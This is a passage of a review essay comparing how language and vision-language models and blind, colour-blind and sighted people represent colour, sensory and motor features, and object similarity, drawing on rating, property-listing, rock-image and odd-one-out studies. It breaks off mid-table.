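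Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages describe colour more than how colours look. But the information can be present even when the distances match weakly. A probe on the sixth layer of Mistral-7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. Distances between descriptions also reflect the descriptions' other content, and "shark skin" does not specify a colour very precisely. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) similarly argues that weak sensory representations in one test don't rule out better ones, and examines whether sensory cues in the prompt bring them out.

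In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), models with separate encoders for text and images match words to 480 measured colour patches. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025) study judgments of images in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*. Using real stimuli removes the problem of codes, but the models have learned from images, so these studies cannot show what models can learn from text alone.

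### What blind people know about colour

People born blind are the closest human parallel to language models in judging colour, because they must learn about it mainly from language. Colour, unlike shape, cannot be perceived by touch or hearing.

In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor (1978) had 16 students blind from early infancy, 16 who lost their sight later and 16 sighted students rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. Multidimensional scaling produced a colour wheel for each group. The early-blind group's wheel had only two mistakes, swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. Five of these students said they had thought of the rainbow or a similar model, but the rankings of the ten who said they hadn't still produced a wheel. They described learning about colours from conversations about things like rubies and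 sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

Individuals differed widely, which the averages do not show. The two-dimensional map accounted for 79% of the variation in the sighted students' rankings and 44% in the early-blind students'. An earlier study by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper, with only six blind adults, found just two clusters, of warm and cool colours. So a person can learn the colour wheel from language, but many seem to learn it only partly.

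Blind people also share some less obvious associations with sighted people. In Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, early-blind people judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

Blind and sighted people differ more over the colours of particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 blind and 20 sighted adults sort the names of 30 animals. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to put into words, so blind people should have done best on colour if they mainly remembered descriptions. Kim and colleagues argue that blind people instead infer appearance from the kind of animal, which works for feathers and wings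 but not for colour.

Another explanation is that people may rarely mention what is easy to describe, such as a polar bear being white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and replied that sighted people's language is little help in learning the typical colours of animals.

Language models are trained on far more text than any person hears or reads, so they are more likely to come across the rare sentences that state a thing's usual colour. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, while in earlier work only half of blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white. Some smaller models mistakenly call bananas green, apparently because writers mention a banana's colour most when it is unusual.

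Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours various objects have, a question that people could answer by reasoning. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. All three gave higher estimates when colour helped an object serve its purpose. Blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 with the average of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of each human group.

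The groups diverged more on the difference within each pair. GPT-4's judgments correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23), while the correlation between blind and sighted people was 0.51. Hauptman and colleagues take this to mean that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. With only 30 pairs, these correlations are imprecise. Hauptman and colleagues also describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images too. The model may therefore not have learned from text alone.

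### Judging what someone could see or hear

Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University also tested knowledge of perception itself. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) asked blind adults, sighted adults, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how likely an observer was to see or hear something. The written scenarios varied in distance (next to the object, across the street or a block away), duration (a glance or a stare) and properties of the object, such as its size.

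Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs. Size, distance and duration also affected GPT-4's answers much as they affected people's. However, both models underestimated how well people can perceive, an error that correlation does not measure. The models may have learned that small, distant and briefly glimpsed things are hard to see, but not how hard they are to see.

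Blind and sighted people's answers about vision differed more in an earlier study, *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, which had 18 people in each group. Both groups thought that hair colour is easier to make out than eye colour, but blind participants' judgments about vision varied more.

### The same answers from different representations

Blind and sighted people can produce similar colour wheels while representing colour differently. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that colour similarity is reflected in the visual cortex in sighted people but in language-related areas in blind people.

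People can also know an object's colour without using that knowledge. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which blind people were less likely than sighted people to use colour to judge how similar everyday objects are, even if they could say that bananas are yellow. A text-only model that answers questions about colour correctly might likewise ignore colour when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Studies of colour-blind people can help separate verbal from perceptual knowledge of colour. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper had people rank the similarity of colours from their names and from the colours themselves. Colour-blind people's rankings produced a normal colour wheel when they were given the names, but one that collapsed along the red–green dimension when they saw the colours. They knew from language that red and green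 are very different, but relied on what they saw when shown the colours.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's almost equally well whether it received colour names (0.79) or pictures (0.77). But the 14 colours spanned the spectrum, so a model could have done well by naming the colour in each picture and comparing the names. Reds that all share one name would be a harder test.

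## Rating words and listing what comes to mind

When a researcher asks someone how strongly "justice" involves emotion, they have to think about emotion. If asked only what "justice" brings to mind, the same person may mention the anger of being cheated, a courtroom or the word "law". Ratings measure what people or models know about a specific aspect of a concept when asked about it, while lists give some idea of what knowledge they use without being asked about that aspect.

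Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of words with two collections of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on general properties, of which Xu and colleagues used seven: how good or bad the thing is, how exciting, how much in control it makes people feel, how large, how masculine or feminine, how concrete and how easy to imagine. The other eleven properties, six sensory and five motor, come from the Lancaster norms, which Gupta and colleagues predicted from embeddings. The two collections share 4,442 words.

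The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all now several generations old. Xu and colleagues asked them how strongly "human beings" experience each word, because when asked about their own experience, the models kept replying that they had no body. The models were therefore predicting other people's experience, whereas the human raters were reporting their own.

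### Three measures of agreement

Xu and colleagues first correlated the models' average ratings with people's, one dimension at a time. The models usually agreed with people better on general dimensions than on sensory or motor ones. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for how good or bad things are, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. One exception was how exciting things are, a general dimension on which GPT-4 reached only 0.64. Of the 77 possible pairs of a general dimension with a sensory or motor one, GPT-4 agreed better with people on the general dimension in 65, GPT-3.5 in 67, PaLM in 76 and Gemini in 77.

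Averages hide disagreement among people, so the researchers also correlated each person's ratings with other individuals' ratings and with single runs of each model. On the general dimensions, the models' ratings matched people's at least about as well as people's ratings matched one another's in 16 of 28 cases (seven dimensions for each of four models). The same was true in only 4 of 24 cases for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, all six from GPT-4.

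Xu and colleagues also report each difference in standard deviations. The table averages these over the dimensions in each group. A positive number means the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | General | Senses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| PaLM | 0.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

By this measure, no model had a larger shortfall for actions than for the senses, although Xu and colleagues conclude that models match people least on actions. The two results probably differ because people disagree more about actions. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), people rated 112 ambiguous words in sentences. One person's ratings correlated with everyone else's average at about 0.64 for the senses, but only at about 0.5 for actions. Low correlations between models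 and people on actions may therefore partly reflect noisy human ratings.

GPT-4 can get a negative score without being more humanlike than a person, because individual ratings contain personal quirks that averaging removes. A model that has learned the consensus can easily agree with a person better than another person does. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, a perfect copy of the consensus would correlate at 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with each of them.

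The third analysis compared each model's representational geometry with each person's, separately for the general, sensory and motor dimensions. For the GPT models, the match was only about 0.02 lower for the sensory dimensions than for the general ones, but about 0.21 lower for the motor dimensions. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no significant difference between sensory and motor. Neither family's geometry clearly shows the steady decline from general to sensory to motor knowledge.

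The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the kind of dimension from the effect of the source of the ratings. Every general dimension came from the Glasgow Norms, whose raters were 22 years old on average, and every sensory or motor dimension came from the Lancaster norms, whose raters were online workers with an average age of 35. Xu and colleagues checked some results against other collections. In one of them, GPT-4's ratings of how easily people can grasp objects correlated with human ratings at 0.88, well above the 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Models can evidently do well on a question about the body, at least when the question is specific and the words name objects.

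### Whether learning from images improved the ratings

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. If images help, the newer models should have gained most on dimensions related to vision. Xu and colleagues correlated people's ratings on each dimension with their ratings for vision. The correlations ranged from 0.01 for taste to 0.69 for how easy things are to imagine. They explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

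This result is consistent with an effect of images, but the models in each pair differed in many other ways. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o on 3,611 words from the Lancaster norms. GPT-4's ratings for vision correlated with people's at 0.69, about the same as the correlation of 0.70 between two random groups of ten people. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.44, even though it also handles sound and video.

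Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take the results of Xu and colleagues as evidence that language alone gives poor knowledge of strongly bodily concepts. They also ask how much sensory experience language contains. Results from newer models suggest that it contains a lot. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. On the five sensory dimensions, the text-only model Qwen3 8B reached an average correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings, while its vision-language counterpart reached 0.30. The two models may differ in more than vision, but the text-only result shows that a model can predict most of the pattern in sensory ratings without visual input.

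Gemini 3 Flash did best on the senses, reaching 0.89. The one dimension about movement remained difficult. Gemini 3 Flash reached only 0.19 on it, and larger models in the same family were not reliably better than smaller ones.

### Listing the properties of abstract concepts

In their main experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues asked for lists instead of ratings. They repeated a German study, Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, in which 60 people wrote down associations, properties or situations for abstract nouns such as "dignity" and "argument". Ten people saw each of the 296 nouns analyzed and listed 3.37 properties on average. Two coders then sorted the properties into categories. For "sympathy", "hug" is a sensorimotor property, "friends" a social one and "joy" an inner state or emotion. "Sun" counts as a verbal association because it is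 only thematically related to sympathy.

Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 of these nouns in English and asked for four properties of each, "as spontaneously as possible". They ran every model ten times and had another model sort the answers. The table compares people with three of the strongest models tested.

| | Sensorimotor | Inner states and emotions | Social | Verbal associations |
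|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7% | 32.5% | 7.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.1% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 13.5% | 7.8% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.2% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 47.9% |

GPT-5.4 gave 19 percentage points more verbal associations than people and 19 points fewer inner states and emotions. The other two categories barely differed.

Similar totals can hide differences between words. Suppose people give mostly sensorimotor properties for "observation" and few for "dignity", while a model does the reverse. Their averages would be identical. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore calculated each category's share of the properties given for every noun, correlated the model's shares with people's across the nouns, and averaged the four correlations. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at 0.375, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.30. They estimated that two groups of people would correlate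 at 0.97. Size didn't help, since Qwen3 8B scored 0.37 and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.20. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

A second experiment used a guessing game in which each participant gave five clues to help a partner identify a word. On 235 abstract words, the best model scored 0.37 and people scored 0.92. The instructions told players not to write whatever came to mind, so the experiment tests how people and models explain a word rather than what they think of spontaneously. Models scored higher on concrete words, from 0.36 to 0.53, while people again scored 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues argue from the models' higher scores that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but it is still large for concrete words.

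### Why the lists do not show a lack of perception

If models relied more on words and less on perception than people do, their lists should contain more verbal associations and fewer sensorimotor properties. The models' lists did contain more verbal associations, but they did not contain fewer sensorimotor properties. They instead contained fewer references to emotions and inner states, which are part of grounding in the broad sense but are not perceptual in the way that shape or pitch is.

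The sensorimotor category is also broad. In people's lists, 14.8% of properties were visual and 13.1% concerned movement, while touch, taste and smell together made up less than 2%. Chlapanis and colleagues did not divide the models' properties in this way, so a model could have matched people's sensorimotor total with a different mixture. GPT-5.4's sensorimotor shares correlated with people's at only 0.33, so it often gave such properties for different nouns than people did.

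The label "verbal association" is misleading too, because it describes how a property relates to the concept, not the format in which a person stored it. Someone might write "sun" for "sympathy" after picturing a sunny day with friends, and the coders would still count it as verbal. Harpaintner and colleagues grouped loose associations and other abstract words, such as "karma", together because they assumed that both reflect language. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* also warns that property lists don't directly reflect what people know, because some parts of a concept are hard to put into words.

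### Knowing a dimension and using it

The ratings make it unlikely that the models lack knowledge of emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of the 751 nouns had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings across the 14 dimensions, about 0.1 below the estimated human ceiling of 0.87. On the four dimensions concerning emotion, judgment and thought, its average correlation was 0.79. Even the smallest models did fairly well on these four.

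Those nouns included concrete ones, so Chlapanis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, using only the three categories that both tasks covered. The 21 models averaged 0.58 for ratings (78% of the human ceiling) and 0.31 for lists (32%). The researchers conclude that models can recover these dimensions when the prompt names them, but that when models answer freely, they do not use the dimensions as people do.

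However, a rater can give "argument" a high score for both emotion and social contact, whereas someone who can list only four properties has to choose between them. When the researchers allowed twelve properties, inner states still made up only 8 to 17% of the three leading models' lists, so the four-property limit does not explain the shortfall.

People's ratings may not predict their own lists well either. Nearly everyone would agree that "funeral" is an emotional word, yet many might list a coffin, black clothes and a church. Researchers could check this by correlating people's emotion ratings for the 93 nouns with the share of inner states in their lists. If the correlation is low, a difference between rating and listing is not unique to models, and the more interesting question is why people and models list different things.

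Asking the models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" the concept made the answers of all three leading models less like people's. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.26 to 0.30, but left GPT-5.4's unchanged.

Part of the difference also seems to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. With the same prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 without this training and 0.36 with it, while Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 without it and 0.37 with it. The versions without assistant training also listed more inner states (about 23%, against 17%), although their share of verbal associations stayed above 40%. Assistant training may lead a model to write about concepts in a more detached way, whatever its internal states contain.

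### Features inside Gemma

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for the missing dimensions inside two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable.

To find candidate features, the researchers chose 425 nouns that people had rated as strongly sensorimotor, emotional, social or abstract, and had another model write ten sentences ending in each noun. They gave Gemma each sentence without its final noun and recorded which features were active just before the missing word. They kept the features that responded to at least five nouns from one category, then prompted Gemma to list properties of the 751 nouns and compared the activity of these features with people's ratings.

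For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations but doesn't explain them, since with 751 nouns the best of ten thousand unrelated features would typically reach only about 0.15. A more serious doubt is whether the features represent the dimensions people rated. One that correlated with sensory ratings at 0.58 responded mainly to edible things, so it may represent food rather than sensation.

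Even so, when the 4B Gemma model rated the nouns directly, its sensory ratings correlated with people's at −0.09. Its internal states contained information related to the senses, but the model didn't use it in its ratings, even when the question named a sense. So a model can fail to use a dimension when rating words directly, as well as in free listing.

In the steering test, the researchers held one feature of Gemma 3 4B at a high value while the model listed properties. An emotion feature raised the share of inner states by 9.4 percentage points, a social feature raised social properties by 14.7, and a sensory feature raised sensorimotor properties by 5.3. These results show that the features can influence what the model lists, which a correlation alone would not show, but they do not establish that the features normally do so. Inner states usually make up about 23% of the properties the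 model lists, so the emotion feature brought their share close to the human 32.5%. But holding a feature high for every noun cannot improve the model's ability to distinguish which nouns call for emotion, and Chlapanis and colleagues say that steering does not close the gap.

### Translation, coding and the human ceiling

The human lists were in German and the models' lists were in English. Harpaintner and colleagues removed German nouns with two meanings, but translation can introduce new ambiguities. Their list includes "present" as an abstract noun, for instance, but an English reader might think of a gift. Translation probably lowered the correlations somewhat, but it can't explain the whole gap, since the models did no better in the guessing game, which used English instructions and words.

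The instructions also used different examples. The Germans' example was "hallucination", with properties such as "colourful" and "loud", while the models' was "sympathy", with one property from each category. When Chlapanis and colleagues chose extra examples from a single category, the assistant models' lists shifted towards it by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so a difference of 19 points must have other causes as well.

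The coding is more open to doubt. The coding model agreed with human labels on 67% of the properties, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other (69%). Replacing the model's labels with human ones changed the average correlation by only about 0.01. But these checks covered only the models' lists. For the first experiment, nobody could apply the new coding to the German lists because the individual properties were not available.

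The definitions differed too. Harpaintner and colleagues also counted a property as an inner state if it described someone's character and implied a judgment of the concept, but the prompt for the coding model omits this rule. A property such as "generous" might therefore have counted as an inner state in a German list and as a verbal association in a model's list, which would add to the reported difference. The prompt also omits a rule that counted any other noun from the questionnaire as an abstract concept, and that omission would reduce the difference. Recoding both sets of lists with the same definitions would show how much of the 19-point difference remains.

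The ceiling of 0.97 looks too high. The guessing game provided about 140 human clues per word, and its ceiling, measured directly, was 0.92. The German study had only about 34 properties per word. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability changes with the amount of data. If r is the reliability of the original data and k is the new amount divided by the old, the new reliability is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

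With r = 0.92 and k = 34/140, this gives about 0.74. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different words and categories. With it, the best model would reach about half the ceiling instead of two fifths, so a gap would remain, but it would be smaller than in the published figures.

Another mismatch is that each human profile combines ten people, while each model profile combines ten runs of one model. When Chlapanis and colleagues pooled the lists of all 21 models, the correlation with people rose from an average of 0.28 for single models to 0.39. Variety among respondents therefore matters, but the models are too similar for pooling to make them resemble a group of people.

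### Training a model on human ratings

If models have sensory knowledge that they don't use, a little training might help them use it. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation between the model's geometry and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

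Training on Dutch ratings also raised the score on English words, to 0.58, so the model had not just memorised facts about English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match for actions also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

During this training, the model received numbers, not sights or sounds. To rate a new word correctly, it had to draw on what it already knew about that word or on the word's similarity to words in the training set. Wu and colleagues describe the change as a reorganisation of the model's representations, partly because training changed which words it rated most accurately. But they examined only the model's answers, and the same result could appear if training mainly taught the model how people use the scale.

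A low score from one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks sensory knowledge. In Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision correlated with people's at −0.08 before training. Lee and colleagues tested the same version of the model and found a correlation of 0.33. They used different words, averaged ten answers, and gave the model the full human instructions, whereas Wu and colleagues asked about one sense at a time and requested only a number.

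The improvement also depended on the task. Training on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception hardly changed the ratings. Training on ratings might likewise leave a model's lists unchanged, but Wu and colleagues did not test lists. If a model trained to rate emotion accurately still listed few emotions, it would have learned to answer questions about emotion without becoming more likely to draw on emotion unprompted.

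## Comparing how models and people arrange images by similarity

A rating of how strongly the word "granite" involves sight would reveal little about what a particular piece of granite looks like.

Researchers can compare what people and models see in particular pictures by showing them pairs of photographs and asking how similar the two look. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, using 360 photographs of rocks, twelve from each of 30 geological types. Their results are some of the best evidence that vision-language models can arrange pictures by similarity much as people do.

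The photographs form 64,620 pairs. People had rated the similarity of such pairs for an earlier study, and Sanders and colleagues had several models rate every pair from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9. The main models were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3-27B, none of which is still current. The researchers also tested the image encoder of a CLIP model and a version of ResNet. These two networks cannot answer questions, so the researchers computed distances between their embeddings of the photographs.

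They then used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of similarities into an eight-dimensional map. They chose a version that uses only the rank order of the similarities, so GPT-4o's map would not change just because it gave lower ratings than people did.

### Aligning two maps

Multidimensional scaling determines the distances on a map but not its orientation. One dimension of a model's map might run from dark, dull rocks to light, shiny ones, while people's map has separate dimensions for lightness and shininess. Procrustes alignment turns, flips, shifts and stretches the model's map until each rock lies as close as possible to the same rock on the human map. It minimises

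Σ‖hᵢ − (SRmᵢ + t)‖²

where hᵢ is the position of rock i on the human map and mᵢ is its position on the model's map. R turns or flips the model's map, S stretches or shrinks each dimension, t shifts the whole map, and the sum runs over all the rocks. Sanders and colleagues then correlated the two sets of positions one dimension at a time.

| Model | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red–green hue | Average of all eight |
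|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The other four dimensions were roughness, how organised the rock's pattern looks, how colourful it is, and something that seemed to involve shape.

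Alignment can produce some agreement by chance, because it searches for the best fit. With 360 rocks, the best combination of eight unrelated dimensions would typically correlate with a human dimension at about 0.15. Most of the correlations are far above that, but those of CLIP and ResNet for hue are not. GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when the researchers gave its map ten dimensions instead of eight, so its ratings did reflect hue, although hue was mostly absent from the eight-dimensional map.

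### Agreement that one correlation can hide

Suppose a person and a model compare four rocks: one dark and dull, one dark and shiny, one light and dull, and one light and shiny. They agree completely about which rocks are light and which are shiny. For the person, though, a difference in lightness counts three times as much as a difference in shininess, and for the model it is the other way round. Adding up the differences gives these distances:

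| The two rocks differ in | Number of pairs | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shininess only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lightness only | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The distances correlate at only 0.14 across the six pairs. Procrustes alignment would stretch one of the model's dimensions and shrink the other, and agreement on both would then be perfect.

The alignment therefore shows whether a model's ratings contain a human dimension, but it removes differences in how much the model and people rely on each dimension. If a model's ratings reflected hue but gave it a tenth of the weight that people do, stretching would hide this difference.

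Seven of the eight dimensions also have ordinary names, so a model could have described each rock in words, such as "dark, coarse and shiny", and compared the descriptions. Sanders and colleagues report that the strong correlations reflect agreement along the whole of each dimension, not just at its extremes. A few crude labels would probably not be enough to produce that agreement, but finer descriptions might be. Having the model rate the rocks from its own descriptions, without the photographs, would show how much of the agreement words can produce.

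### Predicting how people classify rocks

Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the maps could predict behaviour in a different task, in which people had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten geological categories. They used the generalized context model, a standard theory which assumes that people classify a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. The probability of putting rock i in category J is proportional to

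(Σ e^(−cdᵢⱼ))^γ

where the sum runs over the remembered examples j in that category, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between rocks i and j on the map. The parameter c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and γ controls how consistently people choose the most similar category. A third parameter allows for guessing. If there are two categories with one example each, at distances of 1 and 2, and c and γ are both 1, the similarities are 0.37 and 0.14. Without guessing, the model predicts that people will choose the nearer category 73% of the time.

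The theory explained 83.5% of the variation in people's classifications with the map from their own similarity ratings. It explained 89.5% with GPT-4o's map, 86.0% with Llama's, 75.7% with Qwen's, 72.9% with CLIP's and 55.0% with ResNet's.

GPT-4o's map may have done better than the human one only because the human map was noisy, since most pairs had just one or two human ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models supplied a cleaner version of the same structure. When they added five more dimensions that people had rated and let the dimensions have different weights, the difference nearly disappeared (92.8% for GPT-4o, 92.1% for people). Qwen's result rose to 89.4%. Its map had matched the human dimensions best on average, so its weaker earlier prediction was probably due in part to the equal weighting of dimensions.

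GPT-4o might also have recognised the types of rock. If it rated two photographs as more similar because it identified both as obsidian, its map would separate the categories that people were learning and so better predict their correct answers. This advantage would come from knowledge of geology rather than from seeing as people do. Comparing how well the maps predict people's mistakes would help distinguish the two explanations.

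### Finding dimensions in odd-one-out choices

The rock study relied on dimensions that had already been identified, but researchers can also infer dimensions from simple choices. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects which properties matter. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Pereira and colleagues (2019) give the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

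The method gives each object a weight of zero or more on every dimension. The similarity sᵢⱼ of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that someone pairs objects i and j, leaving out k, is

e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢⱼ) + e^(sᵢₖ) + e^(sⱼₖ))

A computer adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, while pushing most weights towards zero. Objects with large weights on the same dimension therefore tend to share a recognisable property.

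Here is an example with two dimensions, which someone looking at the highest-scoring objects might label "food" and "red".

| Object | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.5 | 1 |
| Banana | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1 |

The strawberry and banana have a similarity of 2.25, the strawberry and fire engine 1, and the banana and fire engine 0. The formula gives a 72% chance that someone pairs the two fruits. Removing the food dimension lowers this to 21%, while removing the red dimension raises it to 83%, so food mattered more to this choice. Researchers use this procedure, called a jackknife, to find the most important dimension in real choices.

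### Colour, shape and kind

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 1,854 everyday objects. These form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, of which people had judged 4.7 million. Du and colleagues collected the same number of judgments from ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions of the objects, and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received photographs. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that earlier research had found in people's choices.

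People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had dimensions that Du and colleagues labelled white, red, black, tubular and spherical. The models instead had dimensions for some narrower categories, such as headwear and livestock.

ChatGPT-3.5 was given descriptions rather than the photographs, so it could not use a colour that the description left out. The result for Gemini is better evidence that a model can process a picture and still give colour less weight than people do. But some of Gemini's dimensions concerned shape or colour. Du and colleagues also warn that people may recognise vegetables without having a separate dimension for them. Likewise, Gemini may recognise red without having a separate dimension for it.

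A newer text-only model, LLaMA3-70B, had a similar weakness, predicting people's choices least well when those choices depended on colour or texture. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model descriptions of the objects and used its internal states to make the predictions. Overall, 52.4% were correct, which is more than halfway from chance (33.3%) to the ceiling of about 67.7% set by disagreement among people.

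Networks trained to classify photographs differ from people in the opposite direction. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) extracted 70 dimensions from the image classifier VGG-16 and 68 from people's choices. Two raters looked at the images with the highest weights on each dimension and labelled the dimension visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. For example, "round" and "green" are visual, and "food-related" is semantic. The raters did not know whether a dimension came from people or a network. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the other cases.

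Most of the human dimensions were semantic, whereas VGG-16 and four other networks had more visual and mixed dimensions. The difference was larger when Mahner and colleagues used the jackknife to find which dimensions mattered most in individual choices. CLIP, which was trained on captions as well as images, relied less on visual dimensions than the other networks did, but more than people did.

On this task, people use colour and shape more than some language-trained models do, but less than image classifiers do. A semantic dimension need not be verbal, since someone can see that a thing is edible without naming it, so this result does not place people on a scale from verbal to perceptual. The task may also encourage people to think about what kind of thing each object is. People asked which photograph has the most unusual colours would presumably rely more on visual dimensions.

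### Ratings of words and ratings of pictures

If people's choices depend mostly on the kind of object, a model might predict them better from names than from photographs. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini did predict them better from names. They compared its ratings of 55 objects with the distances that the odd-one-out method had derived from people's choices among photographs. The correlation was 0.75 when GPT-5-mini rated the objects' names, 0.69 when it rated photographs with natural backgrounds, and 0.62 when it rated objects on a grey background. For human ratings of the names, the correlation was 0.73.

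A high correlation with people's judgments of pictures does not show that a model used visual detail, or even received the pictures as input. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgments matched spaces based on language models better than they matched the spaces of vision networks trained to assign category labels. One of the language-based networks had the same design and training images as a category-trained one, so the difference seems to come from what the networks learned to predict.

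GPT-5-mini's ratings of names correlated with its ratings of photographs at only 0.48 to 0.63. If it had replaced each photograph with the object's name, the two sets of ratings should have been more alike. It may have used visual details that the name does not convey, or made a longer description that included the background and the object's position.

### Whether images and text lead to one geometry

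In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on images and models trained on text converge on equivalent representations of the world as they improve. If this is right, a large text-only model could arrange objects much as a vision model does, and the contrast between verbal and perceptual models would matter less.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review the evidence that representations of words and images share a geometry. In one study, a system had to match two new words to two new images using only their similarities to words and images it had already paired. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, a method with no paired examples assigned images to ten classes with 51% accuracy, compared with 10%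 by chance. Neither result would be possible if the similarities among words were unrelated to the similarities among images.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the match will remain incomplete because pictures and captions contain different information. In one of their examples, two photographs of small birds on branches had almost identical captions (a similarity of 0.97) but very different image embeddings (−0.06). To measure such differences across a collection, they calculated the similarity of each pair of items in two models, then took the root mean square of the differences between the models. The table gives the results relative to the smallest, 0.05.

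| Models compared | Relative gap |
|---|---|
| Two related text models | 1.0 |
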